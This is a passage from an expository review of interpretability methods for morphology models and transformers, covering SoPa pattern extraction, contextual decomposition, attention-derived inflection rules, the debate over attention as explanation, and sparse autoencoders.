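| Lemmatization | French | `er`, `s$`, `t$`, `nt`, `ie`, `ns`, `ra`, `is`, `ri`, `^d` |
| Lemmatization | Hungarian | `sz`, `t$`, `k$`, `l$`, `ta`, `tá`, `^k`, `n$`, `kb`, `ró` |

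The French analysis list most closely resembles the endings in a grammar book. It has `ez$`, the regular present-tense ending for "you", and the last letters of *-ons* and *-ent*, the endings for "we" and "they".

Of the 90 entries, 77 have two symbols, ten have three and three have one. None has four, although a third of the patterns normally match four. Ács and Kornai note that short patterns occur more often. A short string is also at least as common as any longer one that contains it, since every word with `ed$` also has `d$`. This bias matters most in Hungarian, where many suffixes have three letters. The suffix *-ban* is not in the list, but its last letter may account for some of the matches for `n$`. The first entry, `l$`, ends the suffixes of five cases, including *-ból* ("out of"), *-nál* ("at") and *-val* ("with"), so a reader can't tell which of them the model distinguishes.

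The one-symbol entries arise when a three-state pattern uses an epsilon transition in place of one letter. Two of the three are a bare `$`, which is the end marker that appears once in every word rather than an ending the model has learned. The marker's score for a given pattern is the same in every word, so a match on `$` shows only that nothing else in the word scored higher. This can still be useful, because the lack of a suffix in Hungarian marks a singular noun as the subject of a sentence.

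### Word endings and the task

The clearest difference between the tasks is the number of entries that contain the end marker:

| Language | Analysis | Copying | Lemmatization |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| French | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Hungarian | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Across the three languages, the totals are 24 of 30 entries for analysis, 10 for copying and 8 for lemmatization. Base rates alone do not easily explain the difference, because the models for all three tasks are given the same words.

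The contrast is probably because the tags depend largely on the ending, while the other tasks require letters from the whole word. It's less obvious why lemmatization has the fewest entries with `$`, since the model has to recognise an ending to remove it. Perhaps most of its patterns match the stem, which it has to reproduce. The only entries with the start marker, `^d` and `^k`, come from lemmatization.

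However, the models also differ in whether the encoder and decoder share letter vectors. Ács and Kornai use one shared set for copying and lemmatization, where the input and output both consist of letters. The analysis models output tags, which are separate symbols, so their letter vectors serve only the encoder. The tasks with few `$` entries are thus also the ones with shared vectors. Training a copying model with separate vectors would show whether sharing matters.

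### Copying as a partial control

Because copying requires no grammar, one could remove every entry from an analysis list that also appears in the copying list for the same language. In English, this removes `s$`, `e$`, `ed` and `ed$`. In French, it removes `s$`, `z$` and `ai`, and in Hungarian `l$`, `t$`, `n$` and `k$`. These entries remain:

- English: `d$`, `es$`, `$`, `o`, `ng`, `g$`
- French: `t$`, `nt$`, `ez$`, `e$`, `er`, `ns$`, `es$`
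- Hungarian: `ek`, `a$`, `$`, `g$`, `á$`, `ak$`

The French list loses little, but the English one loses the past-tense ending `ed$` and keeps `o`. Copying is only a partial control because a copying model also benefits from detecting common endings, which it has to write often. The analysis model may therefore still use `ed$` to choose a tag, even though the subtraction removes it. An entry that survives also need not reflect grammar. The lists stop at ten, so a string ranked eleventh for copying would survive, as would a string that one model learned only because of its random starting values.

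### Matching patterns to tags

The slides also describe a second extraction, which the paper leaves out. Ács and Kornai calculated, for Hungarian analysis, how strongly each pattern's match score correlates with the presence of each tag, and then listed the strings matched by a pattern that goes with the tag, apparently the one with the highest correlation. A further column has the heading "subwords when correct", which the slides do not define. Its contents suggest that it covers words that have the tag and that the model analysed correctly. These are some of the rows, with `$` for the word end:

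| Tag and suffix | Most frequent matches | "When correct" | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | `k$`, `kig$`, `t$`, `kért$`, `ká$` | `k$`, `kig$`, `kért$`, `ká$`, `kal$` | 0.794 |
| "up to", *-ig* | `kig$`, `kén`, `ól$`, `ba$`, `ból$` | `kig$`, `ig$`, `mig$`, `big$`, `iig$` | 0.551 |
| "in", *-ban/-ben* | `an$`, `en$`, `ént$`, `hoz$`, `sza` | `an$`, `en$` | 0.481 |
| "off", *-ról/-ről* | `ól$`, `ől$`, `ak$`, `t$`, `ál$` | `ól$`, `ől$` | 0.417 |
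| "away from", *-tól/-től* | `ól$`, `ől$`, `ak$`, `t$`, `ál$` | `ól$`, `ől$` | 0.376 |
| "onto", *-ra/-re* | `l$`, `rt$`, `t$`, `ig$`, `al$` | `ra$`, `re$` | 0.284 |
| Converb (an adverb-like verb form), *-va/-ve* | `l$`, `rt$`, `t$`, `ig$`, `al$` | `va$`, `ve$` | 0.089 |

The pattern for "in" is better evidence of soft matching than the frequency lists. It matches both `an$` and `en$`, so one detector covers both vowels of the suffix, as a linguist's description would.

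The last two rows have identical frequent matches, which suggests that both describe the same pattern. None of its five most frequent matches belongs to *-ra/-re* or *-va/-ve*. Most words have neither suffix, and in those words the pattern matches something like `l$` or `rt$`. A count over all words therefore mainly records what the pattern matches when its suffix is absent. The same could be true of any entry in the main lists.

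The "when correct" column looks much tidier, partly because of how the words were selected. Every word with the suffix *-va* or *-ve* ends in `va$` or `ve$`, so a pattern that always picked the last two letters and the end marker would produce the same two strings. The correlation is more informative, and for the converb it is only 0.089, even though its entry is as neat as any in the table. If Ács and Kornai used the 2,000 test words and chose the best of 120 patterns, chance alone would produce a correlation of about 0.06. Low values are hard to avoid for a rare tag, especially if the pattern also matches a more common suffix.

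The rows for "off" and "away from" also seem to share a pattern. It matches `ól$` and `ől$` but not the consonant before them, which is the only difference between *-ról* and *-tól*. To choose the right tag, the decoder must get this consonant from other patterns or through attention to SoPa's intermediate outputs. Those outputs reflect partial matches and matches that were later replaced by better ones, neither of which appears in a list of final matches. Since Ács and Kornai report no model without attention, it's unclear how much the decoder depends on the listed matches. Setting a pattern's score to zero, as Schwartz and colleagues did, captures its whole contribution only in a classifier that has no other input. In SoPa Seq2seq, the pattern could still affect the decoder through attention.

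### Measuring the similarity of two models

To compare whole models instead of lists, Ács and Kornai defined a similarity between any two SoPa models that read the same words. For each word d, they take the T patterns with the highest match scores in each model, with T = 10. P₁ and P₂ are the resulting sets of matches. The similarity of the models on that word is:

S(d) = 1/(2T) × ( Σ over p in P₁ of max J(p, q) for q in P₂ + Σ over q in P₂ of max J(p, q) for p in P₁ )

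J is the Jaccard similarity, the number of symbols two matches share divided by the number they cover together. S is the average J between each match and its closest counterpart in the other model, taken over all 2T matches. The similarity of the models is the mean of S over all words and ranges from 0 to 1.

Position matters, as Ács and Kornai show with an example that uses T = 4. The symbols of `^ablakban$` have the positions 1 to 10. One model matches `ban`, `kba`, `lak` and `kban`, and the other matches `^ab`, `akb`, `ban` and `lakb`. Although `^ab` and `ban` have two letters in common, their similarity is 0 because they cover different parts of the word. `ban` covers positions 7 to 9 and `lakb` positions 4 to 7, so they share one position out of six, and J is 0.167. The published table has 0.75 in this cell. Four other cells don't fit the definition either. In the recalculated table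 below, the published values are in brackets where they differ:

| | `^ab` (1–3) | `akb` (5–7) | `ban` (7–9) | `lakb` (4–7) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ban` (7–9) | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.167 (0.75) | 1 |
| `kba` (6–8) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 (0.75) | 0.5 (0.75) |
| `lak` (4–6) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 (0.167) | 0.75 (0.5) |
| `kban` (6–9) | 0 | 0.4 (0.75) | 0.75 (0.167) | 0.333 | 0.75 |
| Maximum | 0 | 0.5 (0.75) | 1 | 0.75 | |

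The row maxima add up to 3 and the column maxima to 2.25, so the similarity is 5.25 / 8 = 0.656, not the published 0.6875. This mistake does not necessarily affect the results for whole languages, which depend on the program, not this illustration.

### Trends across languages

Ács and Kornai calculated the similarity between each pair of tasks in the 12 languages. Lemmatization and analysis were the least similar pair in every language except Quechua. They had expected this, since lemmatization discards the information that analysis needs.

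The other trend is that copying is more similar to analysis than to lemmatization in languages with rich inflection, such as Armenian, Hungarian, Kurdish and Turkish, but more similar to lemmatization in Danish and English. Georgian is an exception that Ács and Kornai don't explain.

Word length may account for much of this. According to the slides, an inflected form in the Quechua data averages 13.6 letters and its lemma only 5.7, so a lemmatizer reproduces about 40% of what it reads. In the Danish sample, which is 95% nouns, the averages are 9.6 and 7.5, so lemmatizing a word is close to copying it. Ács and Kornai attribute the Quechua result to the short lemmas. If the same holds for the other languages, the second trend reflects how much of the word remains after lemmatization more than how the language builds its endings. Comparing Danish words with long and short endings could test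 this within one language.

Ács takes a high similarity between two tasks as a sign that both probably depend on the same patterns. The measure doesn't support this directly, because separately trained models have no patterns in common and S compares only where their best matches fall. Two models can match the same letters for different reasons, and neither necessarily depends on those letters.

The similarity scores are also hard to interpret, because ten matches cover much of a short word. If two models each chose ten subwords at random from a word of ten symbols, with lengths of two, three and four equally likely, their expected similarity would be about 0.76, since each subword needs only one close counterpart among the other model's ten. Ács and Kornai's chart of results runs from 0.40 to 0.80. Trained models can fall below the random value if each model's best patterns cluster on a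 few letters and those letters differ between models. The random value also drops as words get longer, so word length alone could explain a lower similarity in Quechua than in Danish.

Comparing task pairs within one language avoids most but not all of this problem. Ács and Kornai included only words for which both models gave the correct output, generally 40 to 60% of the test words, so each pair of tasks has its own selection of words. If SoPa copies short words more reliably than long ones, the pairs that involve copying contain more short words, which raises their similarity.

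Ács and Kornai also don't report the similarity between two models trained for the same task from different random starting values. Ács found that results were very sensitive to these values in her work on generating inflected forms with LSTM models. A similarity of 0.6 between a copying model and an analysis model would reflect a real difference between the tasks if two copying models reached 0.9, but not if they also reached only 0.6.

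## Extracting character patterns from other networks and comparing them with grammars

The SoPa Seq2seq encoder has built-in detectors, so Ács and Kornai only had to record what those detectors matched. An LSTM has no such detectors, and a match in a convolutional filter doesn't show how later layers use it. For these networks, researchers can calculate how much particular letters matter to an output. *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction* (Godin, Demuynck and colleagues, 2018) measures how much each group of letters adds to the score of a grammatical tag. *Interpretability for Morphological Inflection* (Ruzsics, Sozinova and colleagues, 2021) derives inflection rules from attention weights. Both papers compare their results with linguists' descriptions of the same words.

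### Splitting a score between characters

Godin and colleagues use contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu had introduced for LSTMs, and extend it to convolutional networks. The researcher chooses some characters in a word, for example the final `a` of the Spanish adjective *gratuita* ("free"). The method then follows the word through the network and splits every value z into two parts, z = β + γ. The part due to the chosen characters is β, and γ is the rest. The calculation has four steps:

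1. Convolution: at each position, a filter adds up one term per character in its window, Wᵢ · x, and a constant b. The terms of the chosen characters make up β, and those of the other characters make up γ. The constant stays separate for now.
2. Activation: the ReLU function turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The method divides the result between β and γ, and b now counts towards γ.
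3. Max-pooling: the method finds the position where the filter's total value is highest and passes on the β and γ from that position.
4. Classification: the score of class j, before the softmax, is Wⱼ · β + Wⱼ · γ + bⱼ. The contribution of the chosen characters to that class is Wⱼ · β.

Only the activation step is approximate. Suppose the chosen characters contribute 3 to a filter's value, the other characters contribute −2, and b is zero. The sum is 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Added first, the chosen characters raise the output from 0 to 3. Added after the others, they raise it only from 0 to 1, because ReLU has already turned the −2 into 0. Contextual decomposition averages over all possible orders, so β, the chosen characters' share, is 2 and γ, the others' share, is −1. The two shares add up to the correct total, but so would other ways of dividing it.

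Max-pooling requires no approximation, but the method treats the highest-scoring position as fixed. Without the chosen characters, the filter might score highest elsewhere in the word, so their contribution is not the same as the change in output from deleting them.

A contribution is still more informative than a match score. It includes the classifier's weight for each filter, and it can be negative. It also sums the effects of all filters, so it remains usable even if one filter detects several unrelated strings.

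### The taggers and a planted character

Godin and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a bidirectional LSTM to predict features such as gender, number and tense from each word alone. The convolutional network has 525 filters that cover one to six characters. For a small part of the data, Silfverberg and Hulden had marked by hand which letters express which feature. In *económicas*, for example, `a` marks the feminine and `s` the plural.

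| | Finnish | Spanish | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training words | 53,547 | 62,556 | 16,295 |
| Test words | 2,246 | 956 | 3,538 |
| Hand-marked pairs of word and feature | 278 | 340 | 137 |
| Accuracy of always choosing the commonest label (%) | 82.2 | 72.4 | 69.8 |
| Accuracy of the convolutional network (%) | 94.8 | 88.9 | 90.1 |
| Accuracy of the LSTM (%) | 95.1 | 89.3 | 89.5 |

Before analysing real patterns, Godin and colleagues tested the method on a pattern they had planted. They added an artificial character to the front of some Spanish words with a number feature. A singular word received it with probability p and a plural word with probability 1 − p, so the character perfectly identifies singular words at p = 1 and carries no information at p = 0.5. They trained networks for values of p between 0.5 and 1, then checked which character of a singular word had the highest contribution.

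At p = 1, the planted character had the highest contribution in every word. As p fell, the real singular ending ranked highest more often, and at p = 0.5 the planted character no longer mattered. A faithful method should produce this result. The two extremes are the clearest evidence, because nobody knows independently how much the network relies on the planted character at values in between.

Even at p = 1, a network could label many words correctly without the planted character, because the words keep their real endings, which also indicate number. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoid this problem in a general protocol for text classifiers. They insert made-up tokens into copies of real texts and let these tokens alone determine the label. In the simplest version, one token is enough. In the others, a token counts only if another special token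 is also present, or the label depends on the order of two tokens.

Bastings and colleagues then make two checks on texts that all contain the planted pattern. A network trained on data with the pattern should label nearly all of these texts correctly, and a network trained only on the original data should do no better than chance. Passing both checks shows that the first network uses the pattern and that nothing else in the texts reveals the label. Their LSTM and BERT models reached at least 99.7% accuracy when trained with the pattern and 50% when trained without it.

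Once a network passes both checks, an explanation method should rank the planted tokens first. Some popular methods did badly at this even with simple patterns. Methods can also disagree widely about ordinary text: in one film review, one method ranked the token *eastwood* most important and two others ranked it least important. Bastings and colleagues did not test contextual decomposition, so the evidence for it in convolutional networks comes from the single-character test on Spanish.

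### Agreement with hand-made segmentations

For real words, Godin and colleagues compared the highest contributions with the hand-marked letters. If an annotator had marked two letters as the plural ending, for example, the researchers calculated the contribution of every two-letter sequence in the word and ranked them. The marked sequence was among the top two in 76% to 93% of cases, depending on the language and the network. In a harder version, where the letters did not have to be adjacent, the marked letters were among the top two in more than 67% of cases for Spanish and Swedish and more than 50% for Finnish.

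Some of the misses are close. In the Finnish word *olivat* ("were"), `i` marks the past tense. It has the highest contribution in the convolutional network, but the neighbouring `v` ranks first in the LSTM, although both networks predict the past tense. In Swedish *kronor* ("crowns", the currency), the plural ending is `o` and `r`. This pair ranks first in the convolutional network and second in the LSTM, behind `k` and `r`.

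These percentages need a baseline, which Godin and colleagues don't provide. Two random guesses at one letter in an eight-letter word would succeed 25% of the time, so the networks do much better than chance. A fairer comparison would be a rule that ignores the network and always ranks the last letter first and the next-to-last second. In *económicas*, this rule would place both the plural `s` and the feminine `a` in the top two. The agreement shows that high contributions fall near the end of the word, where suffixes are, but it's less clear how much more they reveal than position alone.

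The comparison also makes the method's task somewhat easier. It fixes the number of letters in advance to match the annotation, so the method doesn't have to determine the length of a suffix. It also excludes the start and end markers, which the annotators had not labelled.

### The most frequent character sets

Godin and colleagues then turned to the whole test set and produced lists much like those of Ács and Kornai, but based on contributions instead of matches. For every word that a network tagged correctly with a certain feature, they found the set of one, two or three characters that contributed most to that tag. The table gives the share of words in which each set came first. An underscore stands for a character that is not part of the set:

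| Feature | Network | One character | Two characters | Three characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish past tense | Convolutional | `i` 71%, `t` 8% | `ui` 12%, `si` 11%, `ti` 11% | `a_ui` 3%, `tii` 3% |
| | LSTM | `i` 69%, `t` 22% | `ti` 13%, `t_i` 12% | `tti` 8%, `iv_t` 5% |
| Spanish feminine | Convolutional | `a` 77%, `ó` 14% | `a$` 34%, `as` 20%, `da` 8% | `dad` 5%, `da$` 4% |
| | LSTM | `a` 69%, `i` 16% | `as` 23%, `a$` 13%, `ad` 7% | `ia$` 4%, `ad$` 3% |
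| Swedish plural | Convolutional | `n` 21%, `a` 18% | `rn` 8%, `na` 5%, `or` 4% | `rna` 7%, `arn` 3% |
| | LSTM | `n` 25%, `r` 19% | `na` 13%, `a_r` 4%, `or` 3% | `iga` 5%, `rna` 3% |

Besides the familiar *-a*, the Spanish rows contain sets such as `ad$`, `dad` and `ió`. These reflect the many feminine nouns that end in *-d* or *-ión*, such as *ciudad* ("city") and *precisión* ("precision"). The Finnish `si` is also a form of the past ending.

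The percentages show how dominant each set is, which a bare ranking does not. `a$` is the top pair in 34% of the Spanish feminine words that the convolutional network tags correctly, whereas the most frequent Swedish pair in that network reaches only 8%. Both the percentages and the ranking can differ between networks that are about equally accurate. In the LSTM, `a$` drops to 13% and falls behind `as`, although the two networks predict Spanish gender almost equally well (84.6% and 84.3%).

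As with SoPa's best matches, every word has a top pair, even if one of the two letters contributes almost nothing. In *firmas* ("signatures"), the top pair is `as`, although the feature in question is gender and the `s` marks number. The network may have learned the combined ending *-as*, or `s` may simply be the least bad partner for `a`.

### *Gusta* and the evidence against a label

Many Spanish words end in *-a* without being feminine, such as the verb form *gusta* ("likes"), which has no gender. The network correctly predicts that gender doesn't apply to *gusta*. If it followed only the most frequent pair on its list, it would tag the word as feminine.

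Contextual decomposition shows that the word's ending contributes positively to "feminine" and is the strongest positive evidence for any of the gender labels. The stem `gust` contributes negatively to "feminine", by enough to change the outcome. A list of the most positive sets would include the ending but miss the stem.

To see whether this holds more generally, Godin and colleagues collected the test words that end in *-a*. Among those that are not feminine, the convolutional network wrongly tagged 44 as feminine and avoided the mistake in 199. A third group consisted of 219 feminine words that it tagged correctly. In each word, they took the set of characters with the strongest positive contribution to "feminine" and the set with the strongest negative one. They then compared the groups with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether values in some groups tend to be higher than in others:

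| Groups compared | Strongest positive contribution | Strongest negative contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 44 wrongly tagged feminine and 199 not tagged feminine | p = 1.000 | p = 0.070 |
| 219 correctly tagged feminine and 44 wrongly tagged feminine | p < 0.001 | p = 0.585 |
| 219 correctly tagged feminine and 199 not tagged feminine | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |

The first row matters most because words like *gusta* have about as much positive evidence for "feminine" as the words that the network gets wrong, so any difference should lie in the negative evidence. Godin and colleagues conclude that the network avoids the mistake by finding enough evidence against the label. The result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the p-value for this difference is 0.070, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and one group has only 44 words.

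Such a difference is also likely because they grouped the words by the network's answer, and a word's contributions add up to the score behind that answer. If the words that didn't get the label have at least as much positive evidence for it as the words that did, they must have more negative evidence or a higher score for another label. The comparison doesn't show how often each of these is the reason. But the *gusta* example doesn't depend on the p-value, and it's enough to show that a positive list can leave out the letters that decide the answer.

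### From attention weights to an inflection rule

Ruzsics and colleagues study inflection, where the input is a dictionary form with a set of tags and the output is the inflected form. In their Italian example, the input is *scolorire* ("discolour") with the tags V, IND, PRS, 3 and PL (verb, indicative, present, third person and plural), and the output is *scoloriscono*.

They started from a model by Peters and Martins, an LSTM encoder and decoder with attention. Each time the decoder generates a letter, it gives a weight to every letter of the lemma and to every tag. The model calculates these weights with sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can set weights to exactly zero. Researchers often display such weights as a heatmap for a single word. Ruzsics and colleagues wanted rules that cover many words, so they convert the weights into a pattern in four steps:

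1. For each letter of the output, keep only the input with the highest weight. In *scoloriscono*, the first seven letters go back to the same seven letters of *scolorire*. The next letters go back to tags: `s` to third person, `c` to present, `o` to indicative, and `n` and `o` to third person again.
2. Label each output letter by its origin. It can be a copy of a letter in the lemma (c), a new letter generated from a letter in the lemma (g), or a letter generated from a tag (f and the number of the tag).
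3. Replace the letters in both words with these labels. The final `re` of the lemma stays as it is, because no output letter goes back to it.
4. Merge neighbouring letters that have the same label. The result is c + re → c + f4 + f3 + f2 + f4.

They then group all words with the same pattern. If a label stands for the same string throughout a group, they replace the label with that string. The pattern becomes c + re → c + scono, or "copy everything before *-re*, then add *-scono*". An Italian grammar would give the ending as *-iscono*. The extracted boundary falls one letter later because the model can copy the `i` from the lemma.

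This rule has no condition for when it applies, and many verbs that end in *-re* do not take *-scono*. Ruzsics and colleagues therefore added a component that splits the lemma into tokens by byte pair encoding and assigns a separate set of attention weights to these tokens. In *scolorire*, which the tokenizer splits into `s`, `col`, `or` and `ire`, only `ire` has a weight above zero, so the extracted condition is "the lemma ends in *-ire*".

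### Coverage and accuracy of the rules

For each of three languages, Ruzsics and colleagues chose one combination of tags and listed the rules that cover at least 5% of the words with these tags. In the table, dots stand for the copied part:

| Language and form | Rule | Example | Words | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, "they" form of the present (255 words, 99% correct) | …are → …ano | *zampicare*, *zampicano* | 149 | 100% |
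| | …arsi → si …ano | *impaperarsi*, *si impaperano* | 40 | 100% |
| | …ere → …ono | *rirompere*, *rirompono* | 23 | 100% |
| | …re → …scono | *scolorire*, *scoloriscono* | 16 | 100% |
| Finnish, "let them" form (46 words, 91% correct) | …a → …koot | *karsastaa*, *karsastakoot* | 23 | 100% |
| | …ä → …kööt | *mylviä*, *mylvikööt* | 7 | 100% |
| | …da → …koot | *promovoida*, *promovoikoot* | 5 | 100% |
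| | …la → …koot | *aaltoilla*, *aaltoilkoot* | 3 | 100% |
| Tagalog, imperfective with focus on the agent (377 words, 86% correct) | prefix, usually *nag-*, and a doubled first syllable | *paalam*, *nagpapaalam* | 142 | 90% |
| | doubled first syllable with an infix, usually *-um-* | *hiram*, *humihiram* | 78 | 86% |

The listed rules cover 89% of the Italian words, 83% of the Finnish and 58% of the Tagalog. They include all three Italian verb classes and both forms of the Finnish ending, whose vowels must agree with the stem's. The Tagalog rules are the most impressive, because the method had to represent doubled syllables and letters inserted into the middle of a word.

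The last column gives the share of words in each group that the model inflected correctly. It does not measure how well the rule predicts the model's output for a new word. Most of these words come from the training data, since Ruzsics and colleagues combined the training, development and test sets. The model's accuracy on Tagalog test words of all forms is only 70%.

The rules describe the model's successes better than its failures. In Finnish, the model gets 91% of 46 words right, which leaves about four errors. All the words under the four listed rules are correct, so the errors are among the eight words that the list omits.

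It's also unclear how much of each rule comes from the attention weights. Lining up *zampicare* with *zampicano* gives "replace *-are* with *-ano*" without any neural network. Because the model's output is correct in these cases, comparing input and output would give nearly the same Italian and Finnish rules. The weights also show which letters the model links to which tags, but these links are the part that agrees least with a grammar. They link the `s` of *-scono* to person, the `c` to tense and the first `o` to mood, whereas a linguist would treat the ending as one unit that expresses all three. When Ruzsics and colleagues put the string *scono* back into the rule, the rule no longer shows these links.

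### How the tokenizer shapes the conditions

The extracted conditions depend on where the tokenizer splits words. For the 23 Italian words that take *-scono*, the highlighted part of the lemma is `re` in nine cases, `ire` in seven, `ir` in six and `cir` in one, although these verbs all belong to the same class. The condition is `ire` for *scolorire* but only `re` for *inzotichire* ("become coarse"), because the tokenizer splits *inzotichire* into in, z, o, ti, chi and re. `re` is useless as a condition because verbs of all three classes end in it. Ruzsics and colleagues acknowledge that the tokenizer influences the form of these patterns and that they may not match a grammar perfectly.

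Better cuts would not solve the whole problem. The verb *servire* ("serve") also ends in *-ire*, but its form is *servono*, not *serviscono*. The model inflects it correctly, and the highlighted token is again `re`. Neither `re` nor `ire` can distinguish *servire* from *inzotichire*, so the model must use something else in the word or have memorised the verb. As with *gusta*, the deciding information is probably in the stem, which the extracted pattern omits.

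The added component makes the model more accurate. Test accuracy rises from 95.4% to 96.7% in Italian, from 93.8% to 94.4% in Finnish and from 65.8% to 70.0% in Tagalog. A version that applies the same component to single letters reaches 97.4% in Italian but is less accurate than the token version in the other two languages. These gains suggest that the component supplies useful information, but they don't show that this information comes from the highlighted tokens.

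### What agreement with a grammar shows

Agreement with a grammar makes an extracted pattern more plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful. The examples above show that agreement can also result from position, correct outputs, or the choice of which patterns to print.

Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. The Swedish plural endings are *-or*, *-ar*, *-er* or *-r*, and *-n*. The most frequent pair in the LSTM's list is `na`, which marks the noun as definite in words like *krafterna* ("the forces"). An annotator would mark *-er* as the plural ending, so `na` counts as an error when compared with the segmentation. But the suffix *-na* occurs only after a plural ending, which makes it a reliable cue for the plural, so Godin and colleagues accept it as a valid pattern.

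The Finnish conditions of Ruzsics and colleagues are a similar case. In a grammar, the vowels of the stem determine the choice between *-koot* and *-kööt*. The highlighted tokens, however, are endings of the dictionary form, such as `aa` and `ää`. These endings already agree with the stem, so a model can predict the correct suffix from them alone.

A valid cue can still have exceptions, as `ed$` does with *embed*. The Swedish word *kvinna* ("woman") ends in `na` but is singular, so `na` alone doesn't determine a word's number.

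### The dispute over attention weights

Ruzsics and colleagues treat a high attention weight as a sign that an input matters to the output. Researchers have disagreed about this assumption since *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested it on text classification, question answering and natural language inference. Jain and Wallace argued that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

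Neither held consistently. In an LSTM classifier of film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and the effect of leaving out each word was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same order. Jain and Wallace could also replace a model's attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction. In one negative review, the replacement shifted the emphasis from *waste* to *was*. Serrano and Smith (2019) concluded more mildly in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a reliable indicator of it.

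Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so replacing them by hand for each text reveals little about the trained network. They also argued that an explanation isn't wrong just because another one exists. Some of the datasets barely needed attention. For example, fixing all the attention weights at the same value lowered the score for classifying news articles only from 0.964 to 0.960.

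Wiegreffe and Pinter then transferred the LSTM's learned attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital records, this network scored 0.753 with the learned weights and 0.404 with equal weights, so the learned weights contain information about which words are useful. But they also trained complete networks that made similar predictions with quite different weights. They accept this as a warning to anyone who wants a single faithful explanation, and defend attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations.

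*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested sparsemax, which Ruzsics and colleagues use in their inflection model because zero weights seem easier to interpret. In three text classification tasks, sparse weights did not lead to a small set of influential words. As the weights became sparser, they agreed less with the importance of the input words. This is because attention usually applies to the encoder's internal vectors, each of which already mixes information from many words. Jain and Wallace's results fit this explanation, since attention weights agreed much better with word importance when the encoder didn't mix words.

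*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive support for either side of the theoretical question. More recent experiments suggest that the answer depends on how one uses the attention weights. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) studied language models, which have many attention heads, each with its own weights. Averaging over all heads gave poor explanations for some models, so the researchers removed random parts of the input, measured the effects, and used them to learn how much to rely on each head. The resulting scores predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that need at least 32 extra runs of the model for every new text.

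Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) are more critical of raw attention weights in *Contribution Weights*, because a token's influence also depends on the vector that attention passes on. A large weight on a very short vector has little effect, and vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. The paper's measure multiplies each weight by the relative length of its vector and by how well the vector aligns with the layer's output. In token-removal tests on four language models, this measure identified the important tokens best and raw attention weights did worst.

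Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly raised the attention weights on articles, prepositions and punctuation marks by 16% to 24%. This had no effect on the behaviour of two language models and a mixed effect on a third, but they confirmed the increase only over short distances. In a study of fake speech detection, *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), attention weights correlated with measured contributions at 0.62 under one test condition and at −0.28 under another, although the weights were equally stable in both. A researcher would have to repeat such a test for each new task.

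None of these studies tested inflection, and Ruzsics and colleagues did not change the weights or the input to see whether the output would change. Their copying patterns are probably the most reliable part of the method, because the model can't reproduce `scolor` without information about those letters. The highlighted tokens are much less certain. The vector for a token such as `re` is an average of LSTM states, which can carry information about every other letter because the LSTM reads the lemma in both directions. A high weight on `re` in *inzotichire* may therefore reflect the stem, which would explain how a token that fits every verb class can accompany the correct choice of *-scono*.

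## Extracting token patterns from transformer language models

Transformer language models mix information across tokens even more thoroughly than the LSTM in Ruzsics and colleagues' inflection model. Each token starts with a fixed vector, but every attention layer adds information from earlier tokens, so the vector for *stop* soon differs between *don't stop* and *bus stop*. A late-layer detector that activates on *stop* may be responding to the phrase, the topic or a word two sentences back.

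Extracting patterns is harder from a transformer than from SoPa, which can trace its best path back to a span of letters. A detector in a transformer produces one number per token, its activation, which can serve as a match score but has no span attached, so researchers have to work out which earlier tokens it depends on. The patterns also consist of tokens instead of letters. If the tokenizer keeps *walked* and *talked* whole, `ed$` never appears as a separate unit, and a detector for past forms shows up as a list of words.

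### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

The most obvious detectors are neurons, the hidden units in a transformer's feed-forward layers. These layers alternate with the attention layers and process each position separately. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) shows one that activates on variations of a Dutch phrase (*de betrokken*), an English one (*a fun, over the top*) and a Swedish one (*kollegers berättigade*).

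A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate such mixtures. Researchers train it on the vectors that a finished language model produces. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form:

- z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)
- x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre
- training loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the language model's vector at one token, and z is a much longer vector of activations, one for each of the autoencoder's *features*. The second line rebuilds the original vector from the features. The loss penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the sum of the activations, and the second penalty pushes most activations to zero. Gao and colleagues' own version drops that penalty and keeps only the k largest activations. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a language model with 124 million parameters.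 A widely used autoencoder for it turns the 768 numbers at each token into 24,576 features. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. But training doesn't label the features, so researchers have to find out what activates them.

### Neuron to Graph, step by step

The usual way to interpret a neuron is to read the texts that activate it most and look for a common theme. Foote and colleagues automated this for a small transformer with six layers of 3,072 neurons each. The model's activation function discourages many neurons in a layer from being active at once, which makes individual neurons easier to interpret. For each neuron, they took the 20 training texts that activated it most, built patterns from ten and kept the other ten for testing.

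One of their neurons activates on `except` when one of several other tokens comes before it. Suppose that one of its top texts contains the words *the bus was late and everyone except Tom left*. The method then works as follows:

1. Trim the text. Find the token with the highest activation, here `except`, and start with this token alone. Add the tokens before it one by one until the activation is at least half of what it was in the full text. If `everyone except` is enough, the rest is dropped.
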